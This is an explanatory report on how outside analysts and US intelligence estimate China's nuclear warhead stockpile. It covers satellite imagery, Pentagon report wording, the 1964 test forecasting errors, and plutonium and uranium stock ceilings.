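# Estimating China's nuclear arsenal without declared data or inspections

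## What China keeps secret and what the estimates count

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. The US government bases its estimate on secret intelligence, while a few independent researchers use satellite photographs, official documents and footage of military parades.

The latest estimates put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure in the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit research organisation. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same figure for January 2026, up from about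 600 a year earlier.

The official figure comes from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military. In the 25th edition, released on 23 December 2025 (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*), the Pentagon wrote that the stockpile had "remained in the low 600s through 2024" and that China was still on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It gave no number for 2025. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, points out that this was the first time in many years that the Pentagon had not updated its count. There is therefore no official figure to compare with the about 20 warheads that SIPRI adds for 2025.

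### What China does not disclose

China has not published a warhead total, and Kristensen and colleagues note that it has published little about the infrastructure behind its arsenal. Since 2017 it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from used reactor fuel) to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In 2020 it began building three fields of missile silos, 320 in all, in its northern deserts. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged that the silos exist, although anyone can buy satellite pictures of them.

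China does disclose some information about its nuclear forces. Its September 2025 parade included a nuclear missile for bombers that it had never displayed before. It notified the United States, France and others before firing an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island in September 2024, and, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, it gave notice again before a submarine missile test in 2026. It also publishes nuclear policy statements that describe when it would use the weapons but not how many it has.

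Unlike China, the United States and Russia spent decades under arms control treaties that required them to regularly give each other data on their missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, and allowed each to send inspectors to check. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) explains that the last of these treaties, New START, limited both countries to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and that its expiry on 5 February 2026 left all three arsenals without a cap. Kristensen and Korda also lost the official data they had used for the American and Russian forces, and they never had such data for China.

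China's secrecy has a military rationale. Because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its forces must be able to survive an attack and retaliate, which is demanding for an arsenal of this size. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, concludes that openness would give an adversary targeting data, and that Beijing resists data exchange because of its doctrine, not as a bargaining position. This argument is stronger for locations than for totals, since a total doesn't reveal where the weapons are, and Britain, with a smaller arsenal than China's, disclosed its numbers until 2021. But an adversary that knew China's total would know how many warheads it had to destroy or intercept, and China may well want to hide that too.

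The most recent opportunity to reduce this secrecy came on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was the first time the three countries' leaders had met in that format. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint declaration. One of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. The declaration repeats the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It contains no commitment to exchange data, declare stockpiles or admit inspectors. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the leaders set no deadline or format for the talks.

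According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement for the meeting omitted China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it will negotiate. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, still describes the condition as China's position, and eleven months earlier the Pentagon had found "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control talks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. At the last formal US-Chinese meeting on arms control, in November 2023, American officials asked China to be more open about its arsenal. China did not follow up, citing US arms sales to Taiwan.

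Even the hopeful proposals would not oblige China to declare how many warheads it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations, for example, suggests that the three countries start with notices before missile launches and a round-the-clock crisis centre in China, and perhaps agree much later to limit missiles and bombers that are ready for use.

### What the numbers count

A country's warhead stockpile consists of all the warheads in its military inventory, whether on missiles or in storage. Deployed warheads are those mounted on missiles or held at bomber bases, ready for use. FAS estimates that the United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 warheads, a large share of their stockpiles. China appears to store nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed a small number, "perhaps up to 34", by January 2026.

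The figures of 620 and 34 can both be correct, because the first counts China's whole stockpile and the second counts only its deployed warheads. China's stockpile is about one sixth the size of the American stockpile of roughly 3,700, and its 34 deployed warheads are about one fiftieth of the United States' 1,800. Comparing China's whole stockpile with America's deployed warheads gives a ratio of about one third, which isn't meaningful because it compares one country's total with only part of the other's.

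The 34 is also much less certain than the other number. It rests partly on Pentagon statements that a few mobile units may carry warheads during exercises, and partly on private remarks by US officials about missile submarines on patrol. Kristensen and colleagues stress that nobody has confirmed the submarine claim. They also think it unlikely that Xi, who has been purging the commanders of his missile forces, would give them warheads in normal times.

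In the December 2024 edition of its report, the Pentagon expected China to have "over 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*. Here "operational" covers all the Chinese warheads that the Pentagon counts, most of them in storage, though a reader used to American or Russian figures would take it to mean warheads on missiles. In the December 2025 edition, the Pentagon used the word "stockpile" instead.

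Estimates also count the missiles that carry warheads separately from their launchers. A launcher is the equipment that fires one missile, and it may be empty. It can be a silo (a vertical shaft in the ground with a heavy lid), a mobile launcher (a large truck that carries, raises and fires the missile) or a tube on a submarine. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that China had 550 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, with a range above 5,500 kilometres) but only 400 such missiles, so at least 150 of the launchers were empty.

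China's land-based missiles belong to the Rocket Force, a separate branch of its military, which organises them in brigades. An ICBM brigade has traditionally had six to 12 launchers; brigades with shorter-range missiles can have more. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 missile brigades, of which about 34 have nuclear-capable launchers or are about to get them. (That this number matches the 34 deployed warheads is a coincidence.)

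Two properties of missiles make it hard to estimate the number of warheads from the number of launchers. Some missiles carry multiple warheads that can each strike a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Pentagon estimates that one version of the DF-5, China's oldest type of ICBM, carries up to five. Other missiles are dual-capable, meaning the same type can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A brigade with dual-capable missiles may have a nuclear task, a conventional one or both, and analysts can't tell which from a photograph of its trucks.

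| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 620 | Warhead stockpile | January 2026 | Kristensen and Korda |
| "Low 600s" | Warhead stockpile | End of 2024 | Pentagon |
| Perhaps up to 34 | Deployed warheads | January 2026 | Kristensen and Korda |
| About 775 | Launchers for land-based missiles able to deliver nuclear warheads | 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 550 | ICBM launchers, full or empty | 2025 report | Pentagon |
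| 400 | ICBMs | 2025 report | Pentagon |
| More than 1,000 | Warheads, as a projection | 2030 | Pentagon |

### Who makes the estimates

Several parts of the US government publish information on China's arsenal, and the Pentagon's annual report is the main source. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, wrote some of the best-known earlier forecasts. The head of Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, testifies to Congress, and an Air Force intelligence centre lists how many warheads it believes each type of missile carries. These sources sometimes disagree. In March 2023 the head of Strategic Command suggested that the DF-31A, a mobile ICBM, could carry multiple warheads, but the Air Force centre had listed it with one in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he had newer intelligence or had misspoken, and they still count one warhead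 per missile.

FAS and SIPRI, the two non-government sources that journalists cite most, publish a single estimate, though journalists often cite one as if it confirmed the other. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the FAS team and also write SIPRI's chapter. According to a footnote in that chapter, its tables summarise the more detailed findings in the Nuclear Notebook.

The agreement between FAS and the Pentagon is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kristensen and colleagues write that they cannot get to more than 600 warheads from the forces they can observe. To reach that figure, they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, many of which may still be empty, leaving about 460 for everything else. They reconcile the numbers by supposing that China has already made warheads for missiles it has yet to field. That may be true, but the estimate of 620 then depends on the Pentagon's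 count and cannot independently check it. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an echo chamber in which governments and researchers build on each other's figures, sometimes without the reader knowing. They add that US statements seldom come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking.

A third group, working in universities, think tanks and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, does much of the groundwork. Decker Eveleth, for example, compiled a list of the Rocket Force's units and bases for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Kristensen and colleagues credit him, Mark Stokes and Ben Reuter with making China's missile forces far easier to see. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium China has for weapons.

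### From sites to warheads

The FAS team draws on material from states, such as official statements, declassified documents, budgets, parades and treaty data; material from non-state sources, such as press reports, think-tank studies and industry publications; and commercial satellite images. The team checks each item against several sources and, where possible, talks privately with officials. Material from states is scarce for China, so the team relies more on satellite images. The team has more confidence in its Chinese figures than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and less than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain or France.

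An analyst uses this material to find bases, silo fields and submarine piers, then counts the launchers at each and judges how many of them have missiles. Finally, the analyst decides how many warheads to count for each type of launcher, which is called the loading assumption.

The DF-26 shows how much the numbers can change between counting launchers and estimating warheads. It is a truck-mounted missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. At a base in Zhangye, in north-western China, satellite images show two new garages with 12 vehicle bays each, so Kristensen and colleagues at FAS put the base's capacity at 24 launchers. They estimate that China has about 300 launchers in total. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 of the missiles, more than one for each launcher. The FAS team assigns the whole DF-26 force only about 100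 nuclear warheads because it believes that most of the missiles have conventional roles. Satellite images support the garage count but not the warhead figure, and the team calls its estimate for regional missiles significantly uncertain.

Fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the warheads, provides a check on the estimates that does not depend on launchers. China cannot build more warheads than its stock of this material allows, however many silos it digs.

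## What US intelligence collected and what it published

In the early 1960s, US intelligence agencies used their estimates of China's fissile material to predict when the country would first test a nuclear weapon. They got both the date and the type of bomb wrong. Many of their secret papers have since been declassified, and a later history based on Chinese sources describes what happened inside China's nuclear plants, so we can trace these errors to their cause.

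### What each method could show

Most of the information came from photographs. Those taken by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, let analysts measure the sides of a building to within 5 feet (1.5 metres) and its height to within 10 feet, according to the CIA's *Chinese Industry From Air*. Corona, the first American series of photographic satellites, covered far more ground. Its last mission launched on 25 May 1972, according to the National Security Archive.

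Neither could see through cloud or into buildings. Smoke or steam might reveal that a plant was running, but interpreters mostly had to work out a building's purpose from its shape, size and power supply, and sometimes they couldn't. In the CIA's *Major Complex Under High-Priority Construction Near Hsing-lung-chuang, China*, they admitted that after two years of rapid building work they still did not know what one large site was for. They had first taken it for a mining complex.

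Because of cloud cover, US intelligence was wrong by several years about when China's second uranium enrichment plant, in a gorge at Jinkouhe in Sichuan, began operating. The plant started in 1970, but in 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) expected it to be fully operational by late 1974, and a 1974 estimate moved the date to 1975. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* explains that the last good satellite picture available for either forecast dated from August 1968.

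The US Air Force detected nuclear tests with sensors around the world that picked up sound waves, ground tremors and the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion. Its aircraft also flew through the fallout and caught radioactive dust on filters. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000) explains that sound and seismic signals helped measure the force of an explosion, but only analysis of the dust could identify the bomb's nuclear fuel. These methods worked well, but only after a test, and they could not reveal how many more bombs China had.

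The agencies did much worse with missiles that moved by road. They missed China's deployment of the DF-2, its first nuclear-armed missile, which began in autumn 1966. In May 1968 State Department analysts were still trying to explain why the deployment was late, and in March 1972 the DIA concluded that China had apparently never intended to deploy the missile in 1966. That same month a Swiss contact told the US embassy in Moscow that China now had missiles that could hit parts of Russia. He was right, since China had deployed the longer-range DF-3 in 1971, but the embassy could not confirm it.

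### The first Chinese test

A bomb's core needs either plutonium from a reactor or uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235, a rare isotope. By July 1963 the agencies knew of one possible source of each. Photographs of Lanzhou, in north-western China, showed a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through many fine barriers in series. U-2 photographs of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, showed what analysts believed was a small plutonium reactor.

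In a 1963 joint estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, the agencies ruled out Lanzhou as an early source of weapon-grade uranium. They calculated that making it would take at least twice the floor area of the plant's main hall, so China would have to extend the plant. That put production in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969.

This left Baotou as the possible source of plutonium. The analysts thought its reactor could have started in early 1962 at the earliest. The fuel would then have needed a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making a device would have taken another nine to 12 months. On that schedule, China could carry out its first test in early 1964, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it ran into a normal number of problems.

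In August 1964, new photographs showed a 325-foot (99-metre) tower at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, with bunkers and instrument sites under construction around it. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, the agencies concluded that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months.

But they had also changed their estimate of when the Baotou reactor started up. Pictures from September 1963 showed construction still going on around it, so they now put the startup in late 1963 or, more probably, early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months from startup to a finished device, which made mid-1965 the earliest date for a test.

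The analysts called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready. They supposed that China had started work on the site early because Lop Nur was so remote, and that other parts of the programme had fallen behind. On balance, they expected the test after the end of 1964, but they couldn't rule out an earlier one because China might have a reactor they had not found.

In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that most of their evidence pointed to a later date (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless announced that an explosion might occur soon, a public warning that proved more accurate than the secret estimate.

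The CIA's scientific intelligence office withdrew the August judgement on 15 October. Chamberlain (1964), in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, reported that the reactor at Baotou had enough electric power by March 1963 and might have started earlier than the agencies had assumed. He now thought a test could come at any time, and in any case within six to eight months. He still dismissed Lanzhou as a source of uranium because the plant was "only partially complete".

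China tested its bomb the next day. According to the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the sensors, seven acoustic stations and 11 of the 13 electromagnetic ones detected the explosion, and the estimated yield was about 19 kilotons, equivalent to 19,000 tons of TNT. Aircraft flew 85 sorties to collect debris, which came from a uranium bomb, and got their best samples near Japan a day after the test.

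President Johnson told the public that the explosion was "no surprise" to his government, in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964). That was fair regarding the test itself, but two weeks later the State Department's intelligence chief told Rusk that no estimate before the test had anticipated a uranium bomb. In *The Chinese Test*, Hughes (1964) found none of the possible explanations very satisfactory. The Lanzhou plant seemed too small and, on the experts' assumption, had been running for only about a year. The Soviet Union seemed unlikely to have supplied the uranium, since China had publicly accused it of refusing to provide even a sample bomb. A second plant was possible, but a diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts of electricity, which was hard to reconcile with what analysts knew of the Chinese power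 grid.

### How the analysts went wrong

The uranium had come from a plant at Lanzhou. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reconstructs the plant's history from Chinese publications. Workers had installed all the diffusion equipment by November 1962 and started the first group of machines in April 1963. The plant began producing 90 per cent enriched uranium on 14 January 1964, and by May a workshop at Jiuquan had made the first bomb core. China had had the core for about three months when the agencies wrote their August estimate.

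In June 1963, photographs showed only two of the roughly 38 transformers that analysts expected to see beside the main hall, which suggested that the plant was far from ready. However, its first machines were already running. By September 1963 the plant looked complete from the outside, as Hughes acknowledged, but analysts found other reasons to think it was idle.

The analysts' main error was in converting floor area into output. Two diffusion plants of the same size can produce very different amounts, depending on their barriers, the flow of gas and the arrangement of the machines. The DIA's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964), written five weeks after the test, suggested that China could have got round the shortage of space by enriching its uranium in batches, passing the same material through the machines more than once. The DIA still had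 no proof, but it now thought that Lanzhou was the most likely source of the uranium.

After excluding Lanzhou, the analysts based their whole mid-1965 forecast on Baotou, which they had misidentified as a reactor making plutonium for weapons. Atomic-Energy.ru describes the plant as a nuclear fuel factory that did not handle separated plutonium. Zhang names only two sites where China made plutonium for weapons, and neither is Baotou.

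US analysts' expectation of a plutonium bomb was reasonable, because China had planned to build one first. China changed its plan after Soviet experts left in August 1960. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was much further along than the first plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, so the ministry in charge suspended work on the reactor and gave Lanzhou priority. The reactor did not start until October 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test.

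The forecast also got worse as the agencies gathered more evidence. In July 1963 they had thought a first test likely in late 1964 or 1965, which was right, though for the wrong reason. They moved away from that estimate after studying newer pictures of Baotou, and then gave this indirect evidence more weight than the nearly finished test site.

The mistake also affected estimates of the future arsenal. Hughes pointed out that if the uranium was a Soviet gift, China might have enough for only one or two bombs, but if it came from an undiscovered plant, the number could be very high. The CIA wanted a closer look at Lanzhou and sent a U-2 over China for nearly six hours on 8 January 1965, the Mail & Guardian reported when the documents became public.

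### The Pentagon's counts since 2020

These are the counts of the Chinese stockpile in the last six editions of the Pentagon's China report, which Congress has required since 2000:

| Edition | Published | Warhead stockpile | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | September 2020 | Low 200s | About 2020 |
| 2021 | November 2021 | No new count | – |
| 2022 | November 2022 | Over 400 | 2022 |
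| 2023 | October 2023 | Over 500 | May 2023 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Over 600 | Mid-2024 |
| 2025 | 23 December 2025 | Low 600s | End of 2024 |

The last two editions came out a year apart, but the dates of their counts are only about six months apart. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US 'increasingly vulnerable'* (2025) reported that the Pentagon attributed the small change to a "slower rate of production". Because the two figures are rounded and so close together, outsiders can't tell whether production slowed for long or only for a few months.

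The jump between 2020 and 2022 is also ambiguous. China may have built about 200 warheads in that time, or American analysts may have found some that they had missed before. The Pentagon has not published the calculations that would settle this.

Erickson (2025), in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*, attributes the delay to the information cut-off date and internal review, and notes that the 2025 edition came out later in the year than any before it. Every edition so far has appeared in the calendar year it was due. If that pattern holds, the 2026 edition will appear by the end of 2026.

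### What outsiders can infer from the wording

The Pentagon withholds the evidence for its warhead counts because publishing it would expose intelligence sources and methods. If China learned that a particular photograph or intercepted message had revealed where it stores warheads, it could move them or change its communications.

The same secrecy applies to very old information. When the Air Force released its history of the 1964 test, censors removed the mention of uranium particles in the debris, although the public had known for decades that the bomb used uranium. According to Burr, they probably did this to avoid confirming what the Air Force's sensors could do. As late as 2000, the CIA was refusing to release its estimates of Chinese nuclear forces from the mid-1960s.

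Outsiders therefore compare each edition closely with the last. Erickson did this for the JL-3, a submarine-launched missile with a range of about 10,000 kilometres. From 2016 to 2019 the Pentagon expected China to put the missile on a future class of submarine. In 2022 it wrote for the first time that China had probably fielded the JL-3 on its existing submarines. The comparison shows to within a year when the Pentagon's published judgement changed, but it doesn't show what prompted the change.

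Analysts also try to reproduce the Pentagon's totals. In *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) could reach the Pentagon's total of 550 ICBM launchers only by counting every new silo, including those still under construction in the south-eastern mountains. FAS also inferred that the Pentagon's warhead count assumed enough warheads for perhaps a third of the 320 silos in the northern deserts. A year later the Pentagon wrote that China had probably loaded more than 100 of those silos, about a third. FAS had apparently worked out the Pentagon's assumption correctly, but this doesn't confirm that the missiles are there.

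The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report no longer mentioned an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Pentagon may have abandoned the projection or simply not repeated it. It is also risky to draw much from a single phrase, because some of the wording is odd. In the same edition, the Pentagon described the DF-21C missile as dual-capable, although the FAS team had always known it as the conventional version.

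### Whether the estimates lean toward the worst case

Critics charge that official assessments exaggerate the threat, and some from the 1960s did. Nine days before China's first nuclear test, a Pentagon office's paper predicted that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975, and that a serious conflict could kill 100 million Americans by 1980. China's first ICBM did not enter service until about 1981. Burr regards the paper as an outlier, because analysts at the State Department and at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, expected China to be cautious. But later intelligence estimates also predicted an ICBM by the early 1970s, about ten years too early.

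The day before the agencies approved the July 1963 estimate, Richard Ewing of the State Department noted that most of their representatives privately expected China to progress more slowly than the text suggested.

US intelligence also often underestimated China. It missed the uranium from Lanzhou, the start of the Jinkouhe plant and the deployment of the DF-2. After China's first nuclear test, CIA director John McCone worried about exaggeration, citing the Air Force's view that China would soon have nuclear missiles. The DIA thought such missiles probably wouldn't be ready before 1967 or 1968, but China deployed them in 1966. Although the Air Force tended to exaggerate, it had also made the best forecast of the bomb itself. In December 1962 it dissented from a draft estimate and predicted a first test in 1963 or 1964.

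Defenders of the official figures reply, correctly, that the agencies have sources that outsiders lack. In 1964 no independent researcher could have sent aircraft to collect fallout. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon wrote that China's satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes. Erickson thinks only the US government could provide this detail.

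Better sources help most when they bear directly on the question. In August 1964 the agencies had secret photographs of Lanzhou but no information from inside the plant, so they relied on an assumption about floor space. Most of China's warheads are likewise out of sight, in storage. If the United States has an informant or intercepted messages that reveal the number, its count could be much better than anyone else's. Otherwise it has to estimate the number from missiles, silos and fissile material, as outside researchers do.

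## How plutonium and uranium stocks limit the number of warheads

As far as outsiders can tell, China stopped making plutonium for weapons in about 1987. Until it makes more, its existing stock limits how many warheads it can build. The usual estimate is 2.9 tonnes, enough for roughly 580 to 970 warheads at 3 to 5 kilograms each.

No one outside China has measured this stock. Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, estimated its size in his 2017 report, using an official history of China's nuclear industry, technical articles, and the memoirs and blogs of retired plant workers. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, a study from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, warn that such recollections are often incomplete and need interpretation.

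### How much plutonium the reactors made

Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A reactor that produces more heat also releases more neutrons, so analysts can calculate its plutonium output from its power:

plutonium (grams) = thermal power (megawatts) × days at full power × grams per megawatt-day

China made its military plutonium in two reactors, one at Jiuquan in Gansu province and one at Guangyuan in Sichuan. The Jiuquan reactor had a design power of 600 megawatts of heat, and in the mid-1970s it ran for about 288 days a year. China has not published how much plutonium it got per megawatt-day, so Zhang used the figure for a similar Soviet reactor, 0.9 grams. That gives 600 × 288 × 0.9 = 155,520 grams, or about 156 kilograms a year. (Zhang's own table has 158, which corresponds to running for exactly 80 per cent of the year.)

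For much of its life the reactor produced less than this. At the end of 1967 it was running at 0.5 per cent of its design power, in January 1969 some of its fuel melted, and it reached full power only in mid-1975. Engineers then raised its output by 20 per cent and Guangyuan's by 30 per cent. Chinese accounts proudly described the two as "2.5 reactors". Zhang points out that this total, 1.2 plus 1.3, is correct only if both reactors had the same design power.

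He estimated the output of each reactor period by period, added up the results and subtracted what China had used or lost:

| Item | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Made at Jiuquan, 1967–1986 | About 2.0 |
| Made at Guangyuan, 1973–1984 | About 1.4 |
| Not made because the reactors also produced tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts warheads | −0.12 to −0.24 |
| Lost in processing (assumed 5 per cent) | −0.16 |
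| Used in about 38 nuclear tests (assumed 5 kilograms each) | −0.2 |
| Left for weapons | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

The largest uncertainty is how much plutonium China produced in the 1980s, when it shifted its nuclear industry to civilian work. Zhang found reports that production fell rapidly but no figures, so he assumed that it fell by half. A cut of 25 per cent would raise the estimated total by 560 kilograms, and a cut of 75 per cent would lower it by the same amount. The reactors' running time is also uncertain. Albright and colleagues note that reactors of this kind often run for less than 80 per cent of the year. At 60 per cent, annual output would be a quarter lower than at 80 per cent.

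### Why the estimates changed

In 1999 the US Department of Energy estimated that China had 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium, according to *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. The Union had itself estimated that China had produced 2 to 5 tonnes. Zhang (2011), in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, estimated that China had produced 2 tonnes and had 1.8 tonnes left. From these figures the Union calculated that China could build about 450 warheads in all, with 4 kilograms of plutonium in each.

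In 2017 Zhang raised his estimate of China's plutonium stock from 1.8 to 2.9 tonnes, mainly because he had found a better figure for the power of each reactor, 600 megawatts instead of 250. One source for the new figure was a 1990 article in an earth science journal by two members of a Chinese government expert panel. The revision raised the ceiling on China's arsenal by about 60 per cent, without any sign that China had made more plutonium. If the stock were only 1.8 tonnes, the 620 warheads that FAS now counts could contain no more than 2.9 kilograms of plutonium each on average.

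Zhang also checked the new figure against satellite images of Jiuquan's six cooling towers. He calculated from their size that they could remove between 84 and 840 megawatts of heat. This makes a much more powerful reactor unlikely, but the range is too wide to distinguish between 250 and 600 megawatts. Guangyuan was cooled with river water and has no towers to measure.

The current figures are still Zhang's. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) used them in 2023, and its *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) again puts China's military plutonium at about 3 tonnes as of the beginning of 2025. The panel's more detailed tables, in the SIPRI chapter by Kristensen and Korda, list 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and cite Zhang's 2017 report. They list 1991 as the year China stopped making military plutonium, four years later than Zhang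 believes, although the amount is the same.

Four more years of production could mean many more warheads. In *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, Swegle and Yeaw changed Zhang's assumptions about how far production fell after 1979 and when Guangyuan stopped working for the military. They estimated total production at 5.2 tonnes instead of 3.4, which they think could allow more than 1,000 warheads even after losses and tests. On Zhang's figures, production without the 1980s cuts would have been only about 1.1 tonnes higher, so to reach 5.2 tonnes Guangyuan would also have had to run at its peak rate for more than three years after 1984. That isn't far-fetched, since Zhang's earlier paper tentatively dated its closure to 1989, but the evidence he has found since favours 1984.

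Two Russian analysts, Esin and Anichkina, estimated a much higher total, relying on private conversations with Russian scientists who claimed to have helped build China's nuclear complex. According to NSI's summary of the Swegle and Yeaw study, Esin and Anichkina assumed a far more powerful reactor that kept making weapons plutonium long after former workers said it had stopped. Swegle and Yeaw found parts of that calculation problematic, although their own estimate is well above Zhang's. They also found that Zhang and the two Russian analysts roughly agree about Jiuquan, so most of the dispute is about Guangyuan.

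### How much uranium China enriched

For uranium, analysts start with the capacity of the enrichment plants. They measure it in separative work units (SWU), which describe the effort needed to separate uranium into one part with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and another with a lower one. Producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 190 SWU, according to Zhang's figures.

China has not published the early capacity of its first plant, at Lanzhou, so Zhang inferred it from later figures. According to a Chinese report, a new plant on the site, with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, had twice the capacity of the old one. According to another source, the old plant had by then grown to 2.5 times its original capacity, so it must have started at about 100,000 SWU a year. Zhang estimates that Lanzhou produced 1.2 million SWU before it stopped making weapons uranium in 1980, and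 that the second plant, Heping at Jinkouhe, produced 2.2 million by 1987.

Zhang subtracted about half a million SWU from this total, mostly for submarine and research reactor fuel and for the extra work of enriching uranium recovered from used fuel. He also subtracted about 750 kilograms of enriched uranium for nuclear tests and small amounts for other losses. That left about 14 tonnes, give or take 3.

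This estimate is lower than Zhang's 2011 estimate of 16 tonnes. Other analysts' estimates were even higher because they thought the Heping plant was larger. In 1972 the DIA estimated that the plant could make 750 to 2,950 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Zhang's figure for its capacity in 1975 implies less than 600 kilograms a year.

The margin of 3 tonnes does not cover the possibility that Heping kept making weapons uranium after 1987. Zhang believes that it stopped, because that would fit government policy and because Chinese experts have told him so, but China has never declared an end to production. The plant still operates, and at its present capacity it could make about 1.2 tonnes a year, enough to double the stock in about 12 years.

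### From tonnes to warheads

China has not disclosed how much plutonium it puts in a warhead either. The following table shows the maximum number of warheads for three amounts per warhead and for Zhang's low, central and high estimates of the stock:

| Plutonium per warhead | 2.3 tonnes | 2.9 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kilograms | 770 | 970 | 1,170 |
| 4 kilograms | 575 | 725 | 875 |
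| 5 kilograms | 460 | 580 | 700 |

If each warhead uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, the central estimate of China's stock, 2.9 tonnes, is enough for about 100 more warheads than the 620 it is thought to have. At 5 kilograms each, the same stock would be enough for only 580. The 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon projects for 2030 would require either a larger stock or no more than 2.9 kilograms per warhead.

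Kristensen and colleagues think China's material could support about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, but not another 1,000 by 2035. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China "probably will need to begin producing new plutonium this decade". Albright and colleagues are less sure how many warheads the existing stock could support, but they also think China would probably need a new source to build more than 1,000 warheads.

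The ceiling is a poor guide to how many warheads a country has built. Britain has 3.2 tonnes of military plutonium, slightly more than China and enough for 800 warheads at 4 kilograms each, but its declared upper limit is 260. The United States has 38.4 tonnes, enough for 9,600 warheads, but a stockpile of about 3,700. Countries keep plutonium in reserve or in the parts of retired weapons. China may do the same, although on these estimates it has less to spare.

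The plutonium ceiling can also be too low, because a bomb can use uranium instead, as China's first one did. China's 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium contain about 12.6 tonnes of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the uranium alone could make about 500. But the same uranium is useful in the second stage of a thermonuclear warhead, which a plutonium explosion sets off. Zhang's figures imply that China used an average of about 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per test. If each of its 620 warheads contains that much, together they hold more than 10 of the 14 tonnes.

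China could also make more warheads from its plutonium by combining it with uranium in one core. Schneider cites a 2021 estimate by Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, that China could have 1,270 warheads by 2030, and at least twice as many if it used uranium or mixed cores. However, uranium cores are heavier, which matters most on missiles with several warheads. Kristensen and colleagues add that a substantially new design would probably require nuclear tests, which China could avoid by adapting a design it has already tested.

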